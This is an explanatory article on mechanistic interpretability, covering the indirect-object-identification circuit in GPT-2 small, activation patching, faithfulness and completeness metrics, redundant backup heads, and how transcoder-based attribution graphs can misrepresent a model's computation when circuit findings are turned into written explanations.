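# Turning Mechanistic Circuit Findings into Faithful Natural-Language Explanations

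## What a circuit finding is and what a faithful explanation must get right

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work consists of finding circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that, according to the researchers, produces one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. A circuit analysis produces a list of components with an effect size for each. Few people can use such a list. Auditors and engineers need an explanation in sentences, which a person, a program or another language model has to write.

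Those sentences can be wrong even when the numbers are right. Explanation faithfulness is the degree to which a text's claims are true of the computation that produced the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. A sentence about a circuit can meet that standard only if it is clear which measurement would prove it false, so the measurements have to come first.

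### Inside a transformer

The standard example of a circuit in a language model comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards. Like other transformers, it splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. Each layer reads the vector at every token position and adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because the model's components only add to the stream, the final vector is a sum of their contributions, and it makes sense to ask how much each component contributed to the answer.

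Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, then writes a transformed copy of the information at the positions with high weights. The weights depend on how well a query, computed at the receiving position, matches a key, computed at each possible source position. The information the head copies is called the value. An explanation can therefore be right about where a head attends but wrong about what it writes, or the reverse. An MLP layer processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Heads are usually labeled by layer and then head, counting from zero, so 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9.

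After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard function then turns the logits into probabilities.

Indirect object identification (IOI) is the task that made GPT-2 small a test case. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary" rather than the plausible wrong answer, "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measured performance with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts the mean was 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 means the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

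Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the reasons for preferring this measure. It is close to linear in the residual stream, so a component that adds one unit gets credit for one unit regardless of what the other components do. It also cancels out anything that raises both names equally, so a circuit found this way explains why the model prefers Mary to John, but not why it expects a name at that point. However, the measure rises when the wrong answer loses as well as when the right answer gains, so general damage to the model can look like an improvement.

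### Ablation and activation patching

An attention pattern shows where a head attends, but not whether the model's answer depends on that attention. To test for a causal effect, researchers change something inside the model and check whether the output changes.

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution, most crudely by setting it to zero. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the contribution's usual average, so Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They instead replaced each contribution with its mean over prompts that had the same sentence structure but three unrelated names. A head ablated this way still passes on the fact that a name belongs in this place, but not which name it is or that one name has occurred twice.

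Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement value comes from a particular second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. In the clean run the model reads the original prompt, and the researcher stores its internal activations. In the corrupted run it reads a prompt with a different right answer. In the patched run it reads the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's activation overwritten by the stored clean value. The result is a share of the lost performance:

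$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference for Mary over John is 4 on the clean prompt. In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the model favours John and the difference is −4. Restoring one head's clean activation raises the difference to −2, a recovery of (−2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.25. A component scores 0 if restoring it changes nothing, 1 if restoring it alone brings back the full clean difference, and below 0 if restoring it lowers the difference further. Scores from patching components one at a time need not sum to 1, because components interact.

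The same scale applies to whole circuits. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) treats the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 as a graph of 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. It selects a few dozen to a thousand edges and measures where their performance falls between the corrupted and the clean score.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the component is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a toy circuit in which C produces the output from A and B. If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone has no effect, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either input is enough for C, restoring A alone works, and corrupting A alone does no harm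 because B still supplies the signal. Running only one of the two experiments could therefore miss part of the circuit.

The choice of corrupted prompt also determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can identify components that distinguish the two people, but not components that establish that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing in both runs.

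Ordinary patching of A alters everything downstream of it. A refinement called path patching restricts the change to a single route between two components, so it can show whether A acts on the output directly or only through B. Wang and colleagues built their circuit largely with this method.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research traced influences backwards from the logits, but the mechanism is easier to follow forwards. The procedure is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

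The first step happens at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write a signal that this token has occurred before, and where. Previous-token heads and induction heads together provide much the same information. The previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, "went", and the induction heads, active at the second "John", attend to "went". Induction heads were already known to raise the score of B after a sequence A B and a later A. Here their output instead indicates the position of the first "John".

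S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) come next. They are active at the final token, "to", and attend mainly to the second "John". They write into the queries of the name mover heads, and the effect is that the name movers attend less to "John". Wang and colleagues separated two signals in what these heads write: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. They patched in activations from prompts where one or both signals were reversed or scrambled, and found that a simple sum fits the resulting logit differences well:

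$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each variable is 1 when its signal is intact and −1 when its signal points to the wrong name. The variable for the name signal can also be 0, when that signal is unrelated to either name. The position signal counts for more than twice as much as the name signal.

In the last step, name mover heads attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy the name they attend to into the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

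Two further classes of attention head complicate this account. Negative name movers attend to names in the same way but lower those names' scores. Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model avoid confident mistakes. The researchers discovered backup name movers when they ablated all three name movers at once. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

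| Class | Heads | Active at | Function on this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | second "John" | signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after first "John" | copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | second "John" | signal the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final token | turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
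| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final token | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final token | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final token | copy names when the name movers are ablated |

That makes 26 heads in 7 classes. An early workshop abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* reports 28, and both figures are cited. Some of the classes have loose boundaries. Wang and colleagues call heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" because they also attend to other tokens, and say their choice of exactly eight backup heads was arbitrary.

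With every head outside the circuit ablated, the model keeps 87% of its logit difference, although what we can conclude from this percentage depends on the ablation and the metric. The circuit also covers only attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so "these 26 heads perform the task" would be an overstatement.

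### Attribution graphs

Whole heads are coarse units, and one head can do unrelated things in different texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a method paper from Anthropic, uses smaller units called features, which are active on few inputs and often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers train a stand-in for the MLP layers built from these features. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and error terms for whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce. The weight of an edge is the activation of the source feature times the strength of its connection to the target. Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes the graph, typically to a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group the remaining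 features into supernodes by hand. In a prompt that calls for the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merge them under one label because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. The graph therefore already contains human interpretation before anyone writes an explanation of it. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. And since the graph describes a stand-in, the researchers check it by suppressing features in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions. They find general agreement, with some deviations.

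### Faithful and plausible are different properties

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers had been conflating plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome here, because the judge will act on it.

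Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not rate faithfulness by reading explanations, because they would need to know how the model works, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust the answer, but every highlight would be false as a claim about the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be faithful in every respect, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

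Language models make the problem worse because they produce fluent text so easily. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that training on human text and human preferences rewards models for explaining their own answers in ways that sound right. The same applies when models write about circuits. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the IOI circuit by OpenAI's GPT-5 that is well organised and mostly correct. But the account wrongly credits the discovery to Anthropic, and it presents head 5.8 as a standard induction head, though Wang and colleagues found that 5.8 gives the relevant token an attention weight below 0.1. More seriously, it says that the S-inhibition heads "actively suppress" John's logit. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, these heads act on the name movers' queries, and John's logit falls because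 the name movers attend elsewhere. A reader without the original paper would have no reason to suspect these errors.

### Two links

An explanation written from a circuit is faithful only if the circuit matches the model and the text matches the circuit, and either condition can fail when the other is met.

An explanation can describe a circuit accurately and still be wrong about the model in question, without the model's behaviour revealing the error. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten training runs of one language model that differed only in their random seed. It looks for the smallest set of heads whose outputs, when replaced with those from a second prompt, make the model give the second prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in one run, while another took five. Those two models were 99% and 97% accurate on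 the task, so an explanation copied from the first to the second would fit the outputs about as well but describe the wrong mechanism.

The opposite failure is to start from a sound circuit and add untested claims. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that strong models usually propose reasonable roles for the components of a given circuit, but fail more often at designing and running experiments to confirm those roles. The paper recommends accepting an explanation, however plausible, only after it has passed a causal test.

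An explanation should be judged claim by claim, because some of its claims can be true while others are false. If a circuit is missing several heads, "head 9.9 copies names" may still be true, but "the model relies on these six heads" is false. A claim can also be too vague to refute, such as "attention heads process the names in the sentence".

### Five kinds of claim in one sentence

Here is an explanation of the IOI behaviour of the sort a careful writer might produce:

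> When a prompt contains two names and repeats one, GPT-2 small predicts the other because head 9.9 copies the name it attends to, and the S-inhibition heads turn its attention away from the repeated name. Head 9.9 accounts for about 17% of the effect.

The sentence names head 9.9 and the S-inhibition heads. Patching or ablation can support that claim, and the evidence for these heads is good. The risk is that a reader may infer that the components it leaves out don't matter, even though an experiment can fail to detect components that do. Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" in the corrupted prompt, and flagged those whose effect was far from the average. They found three of the four S-inhibition heads, only one of the three name movers, and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads.

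"About 17%" is a claim about amount. It comes from *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026), which compared template sentences with model-written ones and measured a recovery of 17.4% for head 9.9. The logit difference was −3.53 on the corrupted prompts and 3.36 on the clean ones, so the head restored about 1.2 units of that gap. The percentage would change with a different corrupted prompt. An explanation can also easily give the wrong quantity. One of the paper's model-written sentences explains the answer by saying that 9.9 gives Mary 66.5% of its attention, but that percentage does not measure the head's effect on the answer.

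The words "copies the name it attends to" assign a role. Patching alone cannot establish that role because it measures only the size of an effect, so Wang and colleagues needed the separate copying test. Writers often take roles from earlier papers instead, but the labels are less stable than they look. Mahale's table cites Wang and colleagues for its roles but lists head 10.0 as a backup name mover, whereas they classify it as a name mover. Head 10.7 was first labeled a negative name mover, but *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) calls it a copy-suppression head, following later work by McDougall and colleagues. A head's role can also depend on the state of the rest of the model. After Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, for example, head 10.7 began to help the right answer.

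The clause about turning attention away makes a further claim, about how the parts combine. Direct evidence supports it. When Wang and colleagues corrupted only the path from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention shifted towards the first "John". The word "because" is more likely to mislead. Many readers will take it to mean that the model would fail without 9.9. That reading is false, since ablating all three name movers reduces the logit difference by 5%, even though 9.9 does carry part of the answer in the intact model. The sentence would need to mention the backup heads to rule out that reading.

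Last, the opening condition specifies the inputs on which all this holds. Patching results cover only the prompts tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. That limit matters here because the model does worse on some similar prompts. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred the wrong name on 0.4% of prompts.

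Even inside the boundary, the sentence may describe two mechanisms as one. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. They found that GPT-2 small's circuits fall into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object comes first or second in the opening pair of names. Head 9.9 appears in both groups but receives markedly different signals in each. When the indirect object comes second, the signal is something like "second item in a parallel pair"; when it comes first, as in the Mary and John example, the signals are vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions and another judged them, so Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But the signals differ however they are described, so an explanation of how 9.9 finds the right name would have to specify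 the word order.

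## Whether the circuit itself matches the model

An explanation written from a circuit inherits the circuit's flaws. The circuit may leave out components that the model relies on, score well under only one kind of test, or belong to a replacement model that computes the same answer differently. Careful wording can often keep a sentence true despite these problems, but only if the writer knows which ones apply.

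### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues evaluated their circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) on three criteria, all of which use F, the average logit difference over the task's prompts. For the whole model M, F(M) is 3.56. For a circuit C, F(C) is the same average after the researchers ablate every attention head outside the circuit.

Faithfulness requires this gap to be small:

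$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit scored 87%. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) and other papers instead use the recovery scale from activation patching. If the model scores 4 on clean prompts and −4 on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores 3 keeps 75% of the logit difference but has a recovery of 87.5%. Writers who report a percentage should therefore state what it is a percentage of.

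A perfectly faithful circuit can omit half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. C₁ alone reproduces the behaviour, yet an explanation that mentions only C₁ is wrong about the model. The completeness criterion catches this error. It requires the circuit and the model to stay close when both lose the same components, so for every subset K of the circuit this gap should be small:

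$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose C₁ is the proposed circuit and we remove all of it. The circuit has nothing left, but the model still answers correctly through C₂, so the gap between the two is large.

Minimality guards against padding. Every component v should matter in at least one situation, meaning that for some K this difference is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

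The criterion needs K because C₁ and C₂ are redundant. If a circuit contains both, removing part of C₁ has no effect unless C₂ is also removed.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test completeness only on a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they built K greedily, adding whichever node widened the gap most, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. For minimality, they found that each component changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's total for some choice of K, which is a weak requirement.

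A simpler IOI circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. That is smaller than the full circuit's gap, even though the simpler circuit was easier to prove incomplete. Faithfulness alone therefore supports the claim that "these heads are enough to reproduce most of the behaviour", but not that "these are the heads the model uses", which is a claim about completeness. The full circuit fails the hardest completeness test.

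### How the test changes the score

The 87% also depends on the details of the experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads; ablating individual connections instead raised the score substantially. The score fell when they ablated with activations from a single three-name prompt rather than a mean over many, and when they ablated at every token position rather than at selected ones. The version that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with individual connections and specific positions, gave a median well over 100%, which means the isolated circuit typically preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

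The score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 for the circuit and 2.5 for the model, a score of 80%. Computing a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by averaging the percentages. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but often not on a particular prompt, so a writer who uses it to explain one answer should check the score on that prompt.

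Some of this sensitivity reflects a real question about what the circuit is supposed to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the right circuit is not in doubt. At each position, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation breaks the program by destroying that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Patching in an activation from another input leaves the information intact, so the connection looks irrelevant. Earlier researchers had penalized three circuit-finding algorithms for missing such connections. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit that fits the algorithms' own type of ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

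The same reasoning applies to the IOI circuit. Mean ablation tests this circuit only on the choice between names, so an accurate sentence would start with the condition, as in "Given that a name comes next, these heads determine which one."

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same difficulty in circuits for a copying task, extracted from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With activations patched in from corrupted prompts, circuits in the four larger models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. With mean ablation, circuit accuracy ranged from 14% to 68% across the models, and with zero ablation it fell to near chance in the larger ones.

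They also measured the effect of a common shortcut in circuit evaluation. A circuit consists of chosen connections, but many researchers test it by keeping every outgoing connection of any component in it. This shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A claim such as "head A passes this information to head B" therefore needs a test that keeps only the chosen connections.

### Overlap with a known circuit

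Researchers who develop faster methods of finding circuits often check them by counting how many components they share with a circuit someone found by hand. Hanna and colleagues show why this is weak evidence. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For a connection from u to v, the estimate is

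$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

Here z and z′ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and the gradient measures how sensitive the loss L is to the input of v. The estimate fails where the loss is locally flat, because a connection's gradient can be near zero at the clean activation even though replacing the activation entirely would change the answer. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, instead averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

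Both methods find circuits that share most of their components with earlier, hand-found ones, but EAP's circuits are less faithful on several tasks. On IOI, both methods level off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from actual patching scores quickly pass 0.8. EAP failed most clearly on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had missed the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, and many of the heads it selected had no input. After the researchers pruned such dead ends, nothing was left of the circuits with 100 and 200 connections.

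An overlap score counts every component equally, but a circuit can fail because it lacks a single connection. A new circuit's own faithfulness score, reported with the ablation used to compute it, would therefore be better evidence for the circuit than its resemblance to the published one, such as the presence of heads 9.9 and 8.6 in both.

### Backup heads and effects that do not add up

In the IOI circuit, backup heads almost entirely made up for the loss of the three name movers. Wang and colleagues found that only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. The ablated model therefore works partly by a different mechanism from the one the researchers wanted to explain. McGrath and colleagues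 (2023) called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, and Bayat Makou and colleagues list it among the reasons why single connections often look dispensable. It also helps explain why Mahale found that removing the heads cited in an explanation reduced the behaviour by only 22%.

An invented example with two heads shows what this does to the numbers in an explanation. Suppose a researcher measures the logit difference in all four conditions:

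| Head A | Head B | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| active | active | 4.0 |
| ablated | active | 3.8 |
| active | ablated | 3.9 |
| ablated | ablated | 0.5 |

Together the heads account for 3.5 units. Ablating A alone removes 0.2 and ablating B alone removes 0.1, so a writer who added these effects would report that the heads explain 0.3 units, or 9% of their joint contribution. If both heads start out ablated, restoring only A adds 3.4 and restoring only B adds 3.3, for a total of 6.7, or 191%. All of these measurements are correct, but the two totals must disagree because neither head is necessary and either one is nearly sufficient.

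The interaction between the heads measures the discrepancy:

$$F(A,B) - F(A) - F(B) + F(\varnothing) = 4.0 - 3.9 - 3.8 + 0.5 = -3.2$$

Here F(A) is the logit difference with only A active. If the effects were additive, the result would be zero. A negative value means that the heads duplicate each other. If each head worked only when the other was active, so that ablating either or both left a logit difference of 0.5, the result would be +3.5. Ablating each head separately would then lower the logit difference by 3.5, the two drops would sum to 7.0, and restoring one head alone would not raise it.

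The Shapley value makes the shares add up by averaging each head's effect over both orders of adding the heads. This gives A (3.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 1.8 and B (3.3 + 0.1) / 2 = 1.7, which sum to 3.5. But "head A accounts for 51% of the effect" would still mislead most readers, who would expect the model to lose half its performance without A. A better sentence gives the joint result: "Either head is enough on its own, and the preference for the right name nearly disappears only when both are gone."

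The 17.4% recovery for head 9.9 comes from restoring that head alone, so writers shouldn't add it to the figures for other heads or treat it as the loss from removing 9.9. Testing every pair among the 26 heads would take only 325 experiments, but these could still miss redundancy among three or more heads. Writers who have only single-head results should say that they haven't tested combinations.

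### Several circuits for one behaviour

Redundancy also means that a search can return different circuits for the same behaviour. *How far can observation take us*, a post from a series on choosing between circuits, describes a network with two hidden layers of two neurons trained to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network is small enough to test every possible subcircuit. Several compute XOR perfectly, and some of these have the same number of connections in different layouts. Adding noise to the inputs or moving them far outside the training range does not show which is right. In a version of the network trained without noise, one subcircuit withstands noise better and another extrapolates better. The post concludes that comparing inputs and outputs cannot identify the right subcircuit, and that researchers have to intervene inside the network.

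Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits in real language models, but their interpretation is more reassuring. In their copying task, the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a mixed control condition, and extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five models, 75 in total. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38% of the connections found in either, and two from different bands shared 37%, so most of the variation came from the extraction itself rather than from specialisation by word frequency.

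The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one band. The additions helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own condition. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping internal activations between bands indicated that the bands use interchangeable representations. The researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The tests detected the two mechanisms.

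They conclude that the 75 circuits show no reliable sign of different computations. However, their tests examined connections between components and would miss differences in what a component carries. Franco and colleagues found such a difference on the IOI task, where head 9.9 receives different signals depending on word order. The two results are compatible because prompts can share a mechanism at the level of heads and still differ in the signals those heads receive.

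"A circuit for copying" is safer than "the circuit for copying" because one extraction cannot show that the circuit is unique. Differences between two circuits support the claim that "the model handles rare words differently" only if each circuit fails on the other's inputs for some reason other than its size. Repeating the extraction helps a writer decide which connections to mention. Between 57% and 82% of the connections common to every condition appeared in all three extractions, compared with 1% to 2% of those specific to one band.

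### Altered prompts

Even after a circuit has been identified, its description may hold only for the prompts it was based on. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the IOI circuit on prompts where it should fail. One variant adds a remark that Mary was happy before the sentence about John and the drink. Both names then occur twice, so a procedure that discards repeated names has no name left to choose. Another variant mentions Mary three times.

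| Occurrences of "Mary" | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| two | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| three | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model got worse, as one would expect, but the circuit's performance barely dropped and ended up far above the model's. Nainani and colleagues traced this gap to how the circuit was isolated. They ablated every path outside it, including the paths from the extra "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition, so only the second "John" could still reach those heads. The S-inhibition heads therefore always turned attention away from John, which happens to be correct. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

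Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. These contained all the original heads plus connections from the added words, with 92% and 85% of connections overlapping. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. That is a fair claim about which heads take part, but the description of what the heads do still fails, because "find the repeated name and discard it" gives no answer on prompts that the model still gets right about 89% of the time. A careful writer would limit that description to prompts in which only one name repeats, and could add that the same heads take part when both names repeat.

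### Circuits for single queries

A user usually wants to know why the model gave one particular answer. A circuit averaged over a thousand similar prompts cannot show this, and ordinary questions do not come with a ready set of similar prompts. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for the circuit behind a single query, which is harder to find. With 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, a circuit for the whole IOI dataset recovered roughly 65% of the model's performance, while circuits for individual prompts averaged less than 50%. Wu and Barez attribute the difficulty to noisy gradients and to scoring connections one at a time, which ignores how they combine. Averaging over many prompts reduces the influence of connections that score highly only by chance.

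They needed a new measure first. On general questions, the usual share of recovered performance swings wildly, because the model may do almost as well on the corrupted question as on the original. Their replacement, normalised deviation faithfulness (NDF), penalises a circuit for missing the model's result in either direction:

$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q)) - L(C(q))}{L(M(q)) - L(M(q'))}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

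For a multiple-choice question q, L is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones, and q′ is the corrupted question. On one marketing question, the model's L was −0.04, or −0.16 after corruption, and a circuit's was 0.10. The older measure gives 2.15, which would mean the circuit recovered more than twice the model's performance. NDF gives 0, which is more sensible because the circuit assigns the right option a higher probability than the wrong options' average, and the model does not.

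To find better circuits, Wu and Barez had GPT-4o write nine paraphrases of each question. They built one circuit from the original and one from each paraphrase, tested all ten on the original question and kept the best. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, 5,000 connections in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct were enough for an average NDF of 0.6. This result is the basis for the claim that 1.3% of the model's connections recover about 60% of its performance on a question. Without the paraphrases, reaching the same score took about 200,000 connections, or 52% of the total.

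The 60% score means that a circuit's result differs from the model's by an average of 40% of the gap between the model's results on the original and corrupted questions, with differences above 100% counted as 100%. It is not the share of questions that the circuits answer correctly. The score also comes from the best of ten candidates, selected by the same measure that the paper reports, so luck will have raised some of the selected circuits' scores.

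Luck probably isn't the full explanation. For one IOI prompt, each circuit had 500 connections, and 66 of them appeared in every circuit. In a separate test on 32 prompts about gendered professions, Wu and Barez switched off gender-related features found in the best and the worst circuit for each prompt. Switching off those from the best circuits reduced the model's bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst. A sentence based on such a circuit should still give the circuit's score on the specific question and the number of candidates, because an average of 0.6 could include a circuit that scores 0.2.

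### Agreement across pruning settings

Attribution graphs also describe single prompts, and their content depends on how heavily the analyst prunes them. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) proposes pruning the same graph with several settings and keeping only the connections that survive every time. In one run, three settings kept 625, 6,917 and 25,478 connections. The consensus graph had 625 connections and retained 0.78 of the influence on the output, compared with 0.93 for the largest graph.

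The consensus graph had 625 connections and an influence of 0.78, but so did the smallest of the three graphs. In this run, agreement between settings therefore added nothing to what the most severe setting had produced by itself. The consensus did retain more influence than the 625 most influential connections from all three graphs, which retained 0.73. In a patching test, restoring activations at the consensus layers and positions also recovered more of the right answer than restoring them at matched locations elsewhere, which supports the choice of locations but not each connection between them.

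Parekh is clear that stability measures agreement, not causal correctness. Adding "This connection appears under every pruning setting we tried" to an explanation is useful because it tells the reader that the connection does not depend on an arbitrary threshold. But all the settings start from the same graph, so if that graph misrepresents the model, the error can remain in all of them.

### Replacement models that take another route

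Such an error can arise because an attribution graph describes a stand-in for the model. The stand-in consists of transcoders, which take an MLP layer's input and use features to predict the layer's output. Training rewards accurate output and few active features, but it does not directly reward computing the output the way the original layer does.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, constructs a case where the two come apart. The original model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each one:

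$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one term handles positive numbers and another handles negative ones. The model processes each number independently. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution. Olah then repeats one particular input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it makes up 5% of the training data. The transcoder now develops a feature that activates for this input and produces the whole answer, so it needs one active feature instead of three. Its output is right, but "the model recognises a familiar input" would be a false explanation, since the original model processes this input like any other.

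Olah largely removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Olah calls the note very preliminary, and the setting is artificial, but it shows that a transcoder can have accurate outputs and tidy features without computing those outputs the way the original does.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) raises the same concern about the type of transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues use, in which a feature can write to every later layer as well as its own. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), with the first layer computing the two XORs and the second combining them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output perfectly using only eight features, all in the first layer, which formed a lookup table from inputs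 to final answers. But the network does depend on the second step, since disabling the single neuron in its second layer destroys the answer. Transcoders trained to write only to their own layer kept both steps.

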